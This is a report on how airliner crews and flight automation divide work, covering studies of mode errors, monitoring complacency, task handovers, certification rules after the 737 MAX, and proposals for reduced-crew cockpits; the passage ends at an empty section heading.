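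NPR's *Air safety on autopilot problems spur investigation* (2011) reports that pilots' limited knowledge of automated systems was a factor in nearly half of the accidents a study group reviewed. This suggests where further improvements might come from, but it does not mean that automated aircraft are less safe than the ones they replaced.

The falling accident rate also does not show that complicated autopilot modes are harmless. Newer airliners also have more reliable engines, and their pilots train in better simulators. Some of the safety gain comes from automation that monitors the flight, such as ground proximity warnings, rather than automation that flies the aircraft. In the example, the one new accident would still be worth preventing, and preventing it would not require bringing back the eight that automation prevented.

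The average safety record of all modern aircraft can also hide a dangerous design. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes within two years of entering service, although earlier 737s had a very good record. That record could not establish that MCAS was safe, because the earlier aircraft did not have it.

Much of the evidence on mode errors does not come from accidents, which is the strongest answer to the objection. Sarter and Woods chose difficult situations for their experiment, but did not choose pilots who had crashed. Woods and Sarter later described the evidence as a funnel. Researchers readily see mode errors and surprises when they watch crews in simulators. These happen occasionally on ordinary flights, usually without serious consequences, and very rarely contribute to an accident. Crews normally recover because they notice the aircraft's behavior in time or switch to a simpler mode.

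The funnel fits both the safety record and the experiments. But it means that a good safety record depends partly on pilots catching mode errors, which is harder near the ground and when they are busy. None of these studies counted mode errors per thousand flights, so they cannot show what fraction crews catch.

These errors have persisted even as pilots have gained experience with the technology. Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022) summarize a 2013 joint review by US regulators and industry, which found that mode confusion continued and that pilots were sometimes reluctant to intervene. According to AIN's *Don't Let the Autoflight Bring You Down* (2024), pilots were still sending NASA reports of trying to work out in flight what the automation was doing. Because these reports are voluntary, they cannot show whether such episodes have become more or less frequent since the 1990s.

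## Automating part of a task or all of it

An autothrottle can hold the airspeed, but the crew still has to check that it is doing so. On Asiana flight 214, none of the three pilots checked in time. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues (1991) treated such checking as a general feature of automation. They pointed out that automating a function does not eliminate it, and does not necessarily give the pilot less to do. Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist then at the Catholic University of America, led a series of experiments on this problem for the US Navy and NASA.

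Checking an automated system competes with the pilot's other tasks for time. In a hypothetical case, balancing the fuel tanks by hand takes 30 percent of a pilot's time, and checking an automatic system takes 2 seconds in every 20, or 10 percent, so automating the task saves only 20 percent. If other tasks take up 95 percent, as they might on a busy approach, the pilot does not have time for all the checks. Checks are also the easiest work to drop, because skipping one usually has no consequence.

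Researchers cannot measure the effect of automation by removing a task and seeing how well people do the rest, because that also removes the work of checking the automation. In Parasuraman's experiments, people had to watch the automated task for faults while they did the others by hand.

### Ways to divide the work

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from the Navy's research, distinguishes between automating a whole task, automating part of it and changing its form. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) also discusses dividing a task by time, so that control passes back and forth. Fuel balancing can illustrate all four.

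| How the work is divided | What the computer does | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| By whole task | Balances the fuel | Checks the result |
| By part | Runs the ordinary pumps | Runs the emergency pumps |
| By stage | Detects an imbalance and chooses a pump | Approves the choice and switches the pump on |
| By time | Balances the fuel for 40 minutes | Balances it for the next 10 |
| By changing its form | Carries out spoken commands | Makes all the decisions, but by voice rather than by hand |

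When the pilot flies one axis by hand and the autopilot flies the other, as in the landing experiments, they divide the task by part. Hancock suggests using this division in very low flying, where the automation could hold the height above the ground while the pilot steers left and right. But he warns that few tasks split so neatly, and that a natural-looking division is not necessarily a good one.

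### Missed failures when other tasks compete

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people catch failures in an automated task. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a symbol centered with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while the computer monitored four engine gauges.

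Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave an early account of the main experiment, which had 24 participants, in another *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* report. A gauge's pointer shifted away from its normal position 16 times every 10 minutes. Usually the computer turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

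One group's automation had constant reliability, catching 14 of the 16 faults in every 10 minutes for half the group and 9 for the other half. The second group's automation alternated between these two levels every 10 minutes.

The groups started about equally good at catching what the computer missed, but after about 20 minutes, people using automation of constant reliability were doing substantially worse. According to a later paper in Morrison's collection, people detected only about 32 percent of the automation's failures, compared with more than 75 percent of faults when they watched the gauges without its help. The 32 percent figure must describe automation of constant reliability, because the group with varying reliability was catching more than 80 percent after the first 40 minutes.

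When people only had to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied, so automation alone did not make them miss failures. They missed failures when its reliability was constant and they also had other work, which is the normal situation in a cockpit.

Parasuraman and his colleagues explained the difference between the groups with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who had argued that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and keep that view if the device continues to behave the same way. Automation that keeps changing gives people a reason to revise their view. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not measure what people believed about the automation.

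It made no significant difference whether constant automation missed two faults in 10 minutes or seven. People who adjusted their checking to its reliability should have looked at the gauges more often when it missed seven. The lack of a difference is the best reason to call the result complacency rather than a sensible decision to concentrate on other work. However, the researchers counted missed faults, not glances at the gauges, so some people may have looked and been reassured by the green light.

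A change in instructions weakens the comparison with manual monitoring. During practice, when people did everything by hand, the experimenters asked them to give all three tasks equal attention. Before the automated sessions, they told people to focus on steering and fuel but also to watch for failures. This change may account for some of the drop from 75 to 32 percent, but it cannot explain the difference between the two groups, because both received the same instructions.

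A person who monitors poorly can still do better with the computer than alone. If the computer catches 14 of 16 faults and the person catches 32 percent of those it misses, together they catch about 91 percent, compared with 75 percent for a person alone. If the computer catches only 9 of 16, the total drops to about 70 percent, slightly worse than the person alone.

For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the automatic monitoring without telling people, so the computer missed every fault. Those who had used constant automation started to catch more faults, but still fewer than the other group. Tan and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which automation becomes less reliable without any indication and people have to infer this from occasional errors while they work.

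Pilots did better than other people but showed the same pattern. In a follow-up study, eight experienced pilots detected about 70 percent of faults when monitoring manually and about 55 percent of the automation's failures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, also concludes that novices and experts become complacent and that simple practice does not prevent it.

No airline would accept equipment that missed even two faults in 16. Parasuraman and his colleagues thought complacency could still matter with automation that was at least 99 percent reliable, if it then failed completely. That is plausible, since people would have even less reason to expect a failure, but it goes well beyond what they tested.

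### Giving the task back for 10 minutes

To keep pilots alert, airlines could have them do an automated task by hand from time to time, since they cannot make the automation itself unreliable. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the same three tasks. People worked for three 30-minute sessions with the engine gauges automated. In the middle of the second session, one group monitored the gauges by hand for 10 minutes before the automation resumed. In a second group, only people who had been catching too few failures did this. A control group had automation throughout.

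An earlier account in Morrison's collection describes 18 non-pilots in three groups. Each group caught about 35 percent of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Two groups could then have a period of manual control, after which they caught about 62 percent, while the control group continued to do worse. Results were similar whether everyone in a group took over or only those who had been doing badly. Experienced pilots who had a manual period also caught significantly more failures than those who did not.

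The improvement faded over the following blocks. In another experiment, people took over the gauges twice, 30 minutes apart, and their monitoring stayed better than before the first takeover. The researchers suggested that repeated manual periods could keep monitoring efficient indefinitely, but the experiment lasted only two hours.

During the manual period, the person has to work without the computer's help, a drawback that these detection rates don't reflect. The size of this drawback depends on the automation, as a rough calculation with the figures above shows. Suppose there are 16 faults in 10 minutes and a person working by hand misses 25 percent of them, or 4.

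| | Computer catches 9 of 16 | Computer catches 14 of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that both miss, before the manual period | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Faults that the person misses during the manual period | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Faults that both miss, after the manual period | 2.7 | 0.8 |

The manual period has a net benefit right away with the worse computer. With the better one, it causes 2.7 extra missed faults and then prevents about half a missed fault every 10 minutes, so it would take 50 minutes to make up for the extra misses. By then much of the improvement would probably have faded. The more reliable the automation is, the harder it is to justify manual periods by the ordinary faults they help people catch. A better reason for them is that they prepare people for a rare and serious failure, which these experiments did not measure.

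Scheduling the manual periods during cruise could reduce the drawback. A pilot has time to take over a task then, and a missed fault is less likely to be dangerous than it would be near the ground. This would be the opposite of clumsy automation. But Parasuraman and his colleagues scheduled the manual periods by the clock and by people's scores, not by how busy people were, so they did not test whether an improvement gained in a quiet period would last into a busy one.

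### Twelve pilots and a targeting task

Dividing a task by stage keeps the person involved all the time instead of for 10 minutes in every hour. Hancock compared this division with full automation in a single-seat simulator. His 12 volunteers were all pilots, with flying experience ranging from just under 100 hours to 5,500 hours.

They had three tasks. The first, which Hancock calls tracking, was to follow a path drawn on the main display. The second was to watch five lights and four gauges at the upper left and press a key when one became abnormal. The third was to look for targets on the ground, each a cube, sphere or pyramid, and fire the weapon that matched the shape.

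Only the targeting changed. In three four-minute trials, the pilots did all of it by hand. In one six-minute trial, the computer found and identified each target and selected a weapon, but the pilot had to check the choice and fire. In another, the computer also fired. The pilots still had to watch it, because the experimenters had told them they would have to report how many targets it had destroyed correctly. It chose the wrong weapon for the last target, and the pilots failed to notice this only once.

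Pilots tracked most accurately with full automation, less accurately with partial automation and least accurately by hand. Hancock's text gives an average tracking error of 1.19 for the manual trials and 1.37 for the automated ones, which contradicts his conclusion that automation reduced the error. The text probably swaps the two numbers. If so, automation reduced the error by about 13 percent.

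Pilots responded to the lights and gauges in an average of 3.28 seconds with partial automation, when they fired the weapon themselves, and 3.81 seconds with full automation, when the computer fired it. Neither time differed significantly from that in the manual trials.

Hancock attributes the half-second difference to where pilots looked. With partial automation, nothing happens without the pilot's consent, so the pilot can safely look away from the target area to check the gauges. With full automation, the computer may fire while the pilot is looking elsewhere, so the pilot has to keep watching the center of the display. This would make full automation more demanding in one respect, even though it requires fewer actions.

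The explanation is reasonable, but Hancock did not record eye movements. Counting may also have slowed the pilots' responses, even if they looked at the gauges just as often, because only the fully automated trial required them to keep a running total of the computer's successes. A real crew would have to notice a wrong shot but would not usually have to count the successful ones.

Hancock had expected full automation to feel more stressful, because pilots would be responsible for weapons they did not control. The pilots' workload ratings and mood questionnaire showed no significant differences between any of the conditions. Trial length may have hidden a difference between manual and automated work, since the automated trials lasted two minutes longer and longer tasks generally feel more demanding. But it cannot explain why partial and full automation received similar ratings, because both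 had six-minute trials.

Hancock concluded that pilots should keep control over firing, but his results do not clearly favor either arrangement, because one produced better steering and the other faster responses to the gauges. He acknowledged that it is hard to decide how much tracking error to accept for a response that is a fraction of a second faster. There may be good legal and moral reasons for a person to decide when to fire, but they do not depend on how quickly that person notices a warning light.

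Both differences between partial and full automation were also only just statistically significant. The test statistics were 2.25 for tracking and 2.28 for response time, and the usual cutoff with 12 pilots is 2.20. With so few pilots, one or two unusual results could have changed either conclusion. Only one of the pilots had professional experience with fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, and most were familiar only with older forms of automation.

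The trials were probably too short for complacency to develop. In Parasuraman's experiments it took about 20 minutes to appear, while Hancock's pilots used each kind of automation for only six. Their excellent monitoring of the fully automated weapon therefore does not show that they would have kept it up for an hour. Nor does the experiment show whether having to approve each shot would keep a pilot alert for longer, since a pilot who had approved a hundred correct choices might approve the next one without looking.

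Where designers divide a task can matter as much as how much of it they automate. In an experiment by Gluckman, Carmody and colleagues, also in Morrison's collection, ten military volunteers and cadets with little or no flying experience did the same three tasks as Parasuraman's participants. In one condition, the computer corrected gauges that read too high, and participants corrected those that read too low. When participants saw a pointer out of place, they therefore had to work out whether they or the computer should correct it.

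The volunteers rated this shared monitoring as significantly more work than leaving all the gauges to the computer, but not significantly different from doing everything by hand. Gluckman and his colleagues nevertheless wrote that it increased workload compared with no automation, and the collection turned this into a design guideline. Their statistical test supports neither the claim nor the guideline. Their results do support the weaker claim that a badly chosen division can cancel the reduction in workload that automation is supposed to bring.

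The volunteers' steering improved significantly only when the computer took over the whole fuel task, not when it left them to operate the emergency pumps. Hancock's pilots also steered best with full automation. In both experiments, doing part of a task still took attention away from steering.

### What a handover costs

When the pilot and the automation take turns at a task, there is no need to decide which of them should handle a fault, as long as everyone knows who has the task at the moment. But the task has to be handed over, and a pilot may be slow or inaccurate just after taking it, giving it up or resuming it. Hancock considers this the main obstacle to passing control back and forth.

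Parasuraman and colleagues found no sign of them in their 1991 experiment with 24 non-pilots. In each of four sessions, 18 of the participants did three tasks by hand for 10 minutes, had one task automated for 10 minutes, and then did all three by hand again for another 10. These 18 were split into three groups of six, each with a different task automated. The other six participants were a control group.

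Automating one task improved performance on the others by an average of 12.5 percent. For example, the average time to notice a gauge fault fell from 3.57 seconds to 2.89. After people resumed doing the task themselves, their performance was on average 3.75 percent better than before the automation, and no individual measure was significantly worse.

However, each measure was an average over 10 minutes, which would hide a brief difficulty at the start. If people steered twice as badly for the first 15 seconds after taking over, the tracking error for the whole period would rise by less than 4 percent. An experiment with six people per group could easily miss such a small increase. In an aircraft, those 15 seconds could be critical if the pilot has taken over because of a failure.

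The benefit of automation was statistically reliable only in the first session. With practice, people got better at doing all three tasks by hand, while their performance with automation hardly changed. Experiments on beginners may therefore overstate how much automation would help experienced pilots. Hancock raised a similar concern when his pilots showed fewer significant changes than students had in earlier studies. He suspected that some accepted findings about automation come from temporary effects in people without professional experience.

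Preliminary results from an experiment by Hilburn, Molloy and colleagues, also reported in Morrison's collection, did suggest that more frequent switching made performance worse. People could have the computer take over the tracking task for two minutes at a time, and there were between 3 and 10 switches in each 20-minute session.

The extra switches may not have caused the worse performance. In half the sessions, people chose when to switch, so those who were struggling may have asked for help more often. Hilburn and colleagues still sensibly warned that automatic triggers that react to every small change in workload could make a pilot hand over and take back a task so often that the handovers outweigh the help.

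Better displays may make it easier for pilots to return to manual control. Morrison's collection describes an experiment by Ballas, Heitmeyer and Perez in which people had less trouble doing so when they could act directly on the objects in the display than when they used a more complicated interface. If this is also true in a cockpit, how well a given division of tasks works could depend on the display.

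### Who should start the change

Either the pilot or the computer can decide when to transfer a task between them. Chu and Rouse's computer transferred tasks when a queue built up. Hilburn and colleagues describe four other kinds of trigger, each with a weakness.

| What triggers the change | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| A specific event, such as a hostile aircraft appearing | The pilot may not need help at that moment |
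| The pilot's measured performance | It may get worse only after help was needed |
| Physiological signs of workload | They may be inaccurate or respond to something else |
| A prediction from a model of human performance | The model cannot cover every situation |

Many designers assumed that the pilot should decide when to switch on the automation, or at least consent to it. Hilburn and colleagues found little evidence for or against this, so they used the tracking experiment to compare the two arrangements. In some sessions, people switched on the automation themselves. In the others, the computer followed a schedule that another participant had chosen and gave a warning before each change. This kept the number and timing of the switches the same, so neither could explain a difference in the results.

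Performance was slightly worse with automation under both arrangements, but the drop was smaller when people had control. This supports letting the operator decide, though the analysis was preliminary. The comparison also put the computer at a disadvantage, because a schedule that suited one person's workload was unlikely to suit another's. A computer that responded to the person doing the task might have done better.

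In another gauge-monitoring experiment, one group could refuse to take the task back from the computer. Early results showed no clear advantage over the group that had no choice. Being able to refuse may matter more in an aircraft, where a computer could return a task just as the controller calls with a new runway.

Tired people may not ask for help when they need it. Harris, Hancock and Arthur, also writing in Morrison's collection, let people switch on automation whenever they wanted. At first, those who were managing the fuel worst used it most, but later in the session, when people reported more fatigue, the worst performers seldom used it. Going without the automation could instead have caused the poor fuel management, since it left people with more work, which may have led to more errors.

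Hilburn and colleagues suggested that the computer might make the better choice when workload is high and the person when it is low. They had not tested this combination. It would also require the computer to detect reliably whether the pilot's workload was high or low.

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* adds that automation should do less when the workload drops, because too little work can be as dangerous as too much. In airliners, the automation usually does more during cruise, when the workload is low. Changing this would mean giving pilots work that the automation could do well. The most recent of the experiments on pilots' monitoring, at Delft in 2025, does not show whether that would be worthwhile, because its airline pilots never passed a task back and forth with the automation over a long flight.

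## What the studies imply for design, certification and crew size

Designers have to divide the work between crew and automation long before airline pilots fly the aircraft. One simple method is the Fitts list, which assigns each task to whichever of the two does it better. Critics have objected to this method since the 1960s, and the research on clumsy automation supports much of their criticism.

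### The argument over the Fitts list

Jordan (1963), in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems*, argued that comparing people with machines to divide tasks between them is self-defeating. The comparison requires an engineer to describe the task in terms that apply to both, such as speed or error rate. But an engineer who can describe a task that precisely can usually build a machine to do it, and the machine will tend to do it better. The comparison doesn't help with the tasks left for people, because nobody can describe those tasks this way. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary, and that designers should work out how the two could do a job together.

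Bainbridge argued that a designer who sees operators as unreliable may try to replace them with automation, but still leaves them the tasks that the designer cannot think how to automate. The result is an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person doing them. An airline pilot's tasks include watching the autopilot, retyping the route when plans change and handling unforeseen events. Each may be a reasonable job for a person, but together they can leave a pilot with little to do for hours and then too much at once.

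In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Dekker and Woods attacked the assumption that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at.") The flight management system, for example, took over much of the steering but created typing, checking and mode selection, which no list of the pilot's earlier tasks could have included. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to spend less effort on who does what and more on how people and automation will coordinate.

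De Winter and Dodou (2014) defended the list in *Why the Fitts List Has Persisted Throughout the History of Function Allocation*. They assessed it as a scientific theory, using criteria such as plausibility, simplicity and generality, and thought it did well. They think it has lasted because it captures the most important regularity in automation, that people automate tasks when machines do them better. They also noted that the 1951 report was more careful than its critics suggest, since it urged great caution in assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over if the machines failed.

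The defense is convincing for the first step of a design, where the list quickly rules out ideas such as having pilots damp yaw by hand. The defense fails at the next step, when tasks compete for time. Suppose a pilot is better than the computer at three tasks, and each takes 30 seconds. The list assigns all three to the pilot, even if they have to be finished in the same minute.

### Principles, levels and requirements

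Billings based what he called human-centered automation on responsibility rather than ability. He argued that because pilots are responsible for the safety of the flight, they must be in command, which requires them to be involved and therefore informed. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to be predictable. In his view, the automation should also monitor the pilots, and each should have information about what the other is going to do. He wanted designers to automate a function only with good reason.

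A system like MCAS, which moved the stabilizer without the crew's knowledge, violates these principles. The principles are less useful for choosing between two reasonable designs, because they can conflict with each other or with the need to limit workload. A designer might keep pilots involved by giving them an axis to fly, but the pilots in Ephrath and Curry's study were slower to notice failures in the axis they were flying. Keeping pilots informed can add to their workload by giving them more messages to read during an approach.

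*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a wider range of options by dividing a task into four stages that they can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In most airliners, for example, collision avoidance equipment detects other aircraft, predicts a conflict and displays an instruction to climb or descend, but the pilot flies the maneuver.

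The model also uses a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at levels 2 to 4 it offers options, narrows them down or recommends one. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 upward it acts on its own and gives the person less and less information about what it did. Hancock's partly automated weapon was at level 5. Chu and Rouse's computer, which announced each task four seconds before starting it, was at about level 6.

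Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to judge each design choice first by its effects on people, including workload, awareness, complacency and skill, and then by the automation's reliability and how much harm a wrong action would do. The scale of automation levels leaves out timing. A computer that acts only with the pilot's approval is rated at the same level in cruise, when the pilot may have plenty of time to consider its proposal, as on final approach, when the pilot may have none.

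*Requirements for Effective Function Allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) includes timing among its five requirements for dividing tasks between people and machines. First, each person or machine must be capable of every task it has, and second, of all its tasks together. Third, the division must be workable with a reasonable amount of teamwork. Fourth, it must suit the way the work changes over time. Fifth, it should result from deliberate decisions, whereas Bainbridge described operators being left with the tasks designers could not automate.

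The Fitts list covers only the first of these. A clumsy system can pass that test and still fail on combined workload and how the work changes during the flight. Feigh and Pritchett also distinguished the authority to act from responsibility for the outcome. If the automation acts but the pilot is responsible, the pilot has to monitor it, and the designer should count that monitoring as work.

### A procedure, applied to a runway-change aid

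These requirements and the experiments suggest a procedure for deciding whether a new aid is worth having:

1. List the crew's tasks in each phase of flight, including tasks that arise only when plans change.
2. For each task, decide who acts and who is responsible for the result.
3. Count set-up, checking and communication as tasks, and estimate how long they take.
4. Add up the work in the busiest few minutes, not just over the whole flight.
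5. Repeat the calculation with the automation failing and the pilot taking over.

Suppose a manufacturer proposes an aid for late runway changes. The controller sends the new runway as a text message, the aid drafts the new approach in the flight management computer, and the pilot checks the draft and accepts or rejects it. The times below are made up and assume, as in the earlier example, that the change is announced 180 seconds before landing. In that example, typing the approach by hand brought the busier pilot's work to 190 seconds, and using the mode control panel brought it to 165.

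| Task | Who acts | Who is responsible | Pilot's time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach work | Pilot | Pilot | 100 |
| Tuning, chart and plan | Pilot | Pilot | 40 |
| Entering the new approach | Aid | Pilot | 0 |
| Checking the entries | Pilot | Pilot | 20 |
| Accepting or rejecting the draft | Pilot | Pilot | 4 |
| Total | | | 164 |

The aid saves 26 seconds compared with typing, but only one second compared with the knobs. It does the typing, but the pilot is still responsible for the result and so has to check it (third row). A display that highlighted the differences between the old and new routes might shorten the check, but a faster computer would not. If the display cut the checking to 10 seconds, the total would fall to 154 seconds.

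Suppose the draft contains a wrong altitude. The pilot notices it, rejects the draft and uses the knobs instead, which adds 25 seconds and brings the total to 179. That leaves one second to spare, compared with 15 for a pilot who used the knobs from the start.

If one draft in 20 is wrong, the average time with the aid is about 155 seconds, still 10 seconds faster than with the knobs. But on one late change in 20, the aid would use up nearly all of the crew's time close to the ground. A designer who looked only at the average would miss this and approve the aid. One solution is to disable the aid when too little time remains to recover from a bad draft, and have crews use the knobs instead. Crews could still use the aid for somewhat earlier changes, when they have time to check its drafts.

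The calculation assumes that the pilot notices the wrong altitude. To allow for complacency, a simulator test should include a long run of good drafts before a bad one. It should also include a second runway change while the pilot is still checking the first. Estimated times are good enough to reject a poor design early, but only tests with airline pilots can show how long the tasks take and how much the times vary.

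Tests also need to include combinations of failures. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes a Qantas Airbus A380 that lost an engine after leaving Singapore in 2010, when debris from the engine damaged many other systems. The crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to alerts, which often called for actions they had already completed, while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance. They eventually set the alerts aside, worked out what was still functioning and landed safely. Each instruction may have been sensible for the fault that triggered it, so testing one fault at a time could have missed the problem.

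Ordinary interruptions can also delay critical steps. In 2007, the crew of an American Airlines MD-82 with an engine fire interrupted the fire checklist several times for other tasks, such as telling the flight attendants that they were returning to the airport. According to Mosier and colleagues, US investigators found that the delay in completing critical items, including shutting off fuel to the burning engine, contributed to further failures.

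### What certification demands

Regulators set requirements for the equipment that crews use, but they don't prescribe how manufacturers should divide tasks between pilots and automation. The main rule, 25.1302, has nearly the same wording in the US code and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) code. Europe adopted it in 2007 and the United States in 2013.

Under this rule, a manufacturer must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks its intended function involves. The manufacturer must consider each system both alone and in combination with the others. Controls and information must be clear, and pilots must be able to reach and use them in a way that fits how urgent, frequent and long the tasks are. Pilots must be able to tell what effect their actions have had if safety depends on knowing it. The equipment must behave predictably and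 unambiguously, and it must let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also help crews manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

The manufacturer of the runway-change aid would have to show that pilots could tell a draft route from the active one, and could check and reject the draft in the time they had. The requirement to consider systems in combination would make it harder to justify testing the aid only on a quiet approach.

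The manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance on how to demonstrate compliance. Under FAA and EASA guidance, equipment gets more scrutiny if it is new, complex or closely integrated with other systems. A description or a comparison with an approved design may be enough for a familiar knob, but new equipment may need analysis, evaluations with pilots in a mock-up or simulator, and tests in the aircraft or a simulator that closely matches it.

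The rule addresses many of the problems that Sarter and Woods found with modes, but it leaves much to judgment. For example, it sets no numerical limit on a pilot's workload. It also assumes that pilots are trained, so the strength of a manufacturer's case depends on how accurate its assumptions about training are.

### Changes after the 737 MAX

Manufacturers' assumptions about pilots were a central issue after the 737 MAX accidents. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an airliner's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. For significant changes to an existing design, the act also calls for safety assessments that consider the effects of a failure on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times.

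The act also covered alerts. According to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), since December 2022 the FAA may not certify a new or modified airliner type unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew prioritize their responses. Congress exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10, which Boeing was still trying to certify. In return, Boeing had to add safety improvements to the MAX family, including a way for pilots to shut off a false stall warning like the one that continued throughout the Lion Air flight.

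Europe has had similar alerting standards since 2011, but they apply mainly to new designs. EASA now plans to require already-certified large aircraft to meet them as far as possible. It expects to consult on a proposal in 2028 and decide in 2029, and may commission a human factors study to compare the options.

EASA, the FAA and four other authorities are also revising the changed product rule, which determines how much of a modified aircraft must meet current standards. The MAX was a modified version of a 1960s aircraft. This reform could matter more than the alerting standards, because a manufacturer that can keep an old cockpit has a strong reason to keep the same division of tasks between pilots and automation.

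### Which tasks the second pilot does

Removing a pilot changes the division of tasks more than adding any single aid does. EASA explains that the European rule requires two pilots at the controls on commercial flights in any jet and in any other aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. There are two main proposals to relax it. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept, and both would be present for takeoff and landing. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole flight alone.

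EASA commissioned a study of both proposals from a group led by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research center. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, examined the cruise proposal one scenario at a time, using interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. Their findings can be used to trace where each of the second pilot's tasks would go.

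| Second pilot's task | Who or what would do it in cruise | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to controllers | The remaining pilot, with more text messages | More work for one person |
| Cross-checking decisions | The aircraft for predictable tasks, otherwise the remaining pilot | People are poor at catching their own errors |
| Noticing that a colleague is ill or asleep | Sensors, or visits from the cabin crew | Sensors miss subtle cases, and visits may come too late |
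| Helping with a system failure | Automation that displays each step | Complex failures can still create a high workload |
| Taking over the aircraft | The autopilot, until the sleeping pilot is ready | The pilot may need up to 35 minutes to wake fully |

Cross-checking is the hardest task to replace. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a pilot makes a wrong decision once in 100 flights. If a colleague catches 90 percent of these errors, one error per 1,000 flights goes uncaught. If a pilot flying alone catches only half of them, the rate is one per 200 flights. A lone pilot may miss more because the misunderstanding that led to the decision will often make it look right when the pilot rechecks it.

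The arrangement also fits the pattern of clumsy automation. One pilot can easily do the work in a normal cruise, but before the other pilot leaves to rest, the crew has to discuss the state of the aircraft, the route ahead and what to do if something goes wrong. They need another briefing when that pilot returns, and Rutten and colleagues count both briefings as added work. If a failure cuts the rest short, the remaining pilot has to handle the failure, wake the other pilot and then explain the situation.

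Suppose a failure creates six minutes of work in the first five minutes. Two pilots who share it equally are each busy 60 percent of the time. One pilot alone would need 120 percent of the available time, or 140 percent if waking and updating the colleague takes another minute. Automation could reduce these figures, but only if it kept working during the failure. In the NLR study, pilots considered a working autopilot necessary for handling a complex failure alone.

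### What the simulators showed

NASA and the FAA compared crews of different sizes in an airliner simulator with motion (Bailey, Kramer and colleagues, *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, 2017). Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload than crews of two, and rated safety and their own performance as significantly worse. But pilots overcame the simulated failures whatever the size of the crew.

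NASA also ran four simulator studies in which pilots flew alone, with varying help from the ground, on complete flights that included failures and diversions. Again, one pilot could complete the flights, though the results suggested that some situations would probably overwhelm a pilot alone. Airliners must already allow for one pilot becoming incapacitated, so it is unsurprising that the other can sometimes manage alone.

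A safe landing in every trial is weak evidence that one pilot is as safe as two. Suppose two pilots would lose control in 1 of every 1,000 serious failures, and a single pilot in 1 of every 200. A study with 36 single-pilot trials would still have an 83 percent chance of recording no loss of control. The ratings of workload and safety are more informative, because they can reveal a smaller safety margin even when every trial ends in a safe landing.

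The European experiments tested the cruise proposal more directly. In an Airbus A320 simulator, pilots left alone rated their workload at or below "a comfortable, busy pace," but were bored. Eighty percent of the crews reported high fatigue during this period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Low workload was therefore itself a problem, and an aid that reduced it further would not help. The experiments had few participants, so these results do not give exact rates.

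Crews dealt with an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one. This is only partly reassuring, because the resting pilot was already awake and had been back in the cockpit for less than three minutes when the fire started. Crews also said it was hard to start working as a team again. The experimenters had not given them a briefing procedure, and a good one might have helped.

In a simulated A350 flight, a passenger fell ill while one pilot was resting. Pilots who called their colleague back early had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only when the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Many pilots had trouble following the rule that the returning pilot should wait before taking part. They thought a fixed waiting time was unrealistic, especially if the captain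 was the one waking up.

After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A sleeping pilot would have to wake, realize what had happened and put on an oxygen mask in that time. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether this was feasible.

The researchers concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate that the cruise proposal was as safe as flying with two pilots. The main problems they named were incapacitation, cross-checking and the effects of waking from sleep. Going to the toilet was another, because the pilot flying would have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours. Manufacturers had not shared the details of the systems they were developing, so the researchers could not assess them. The conclusion applies to existing cockpits and known technology, and a future cockpit might do better.

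### One pilot for the whole flight

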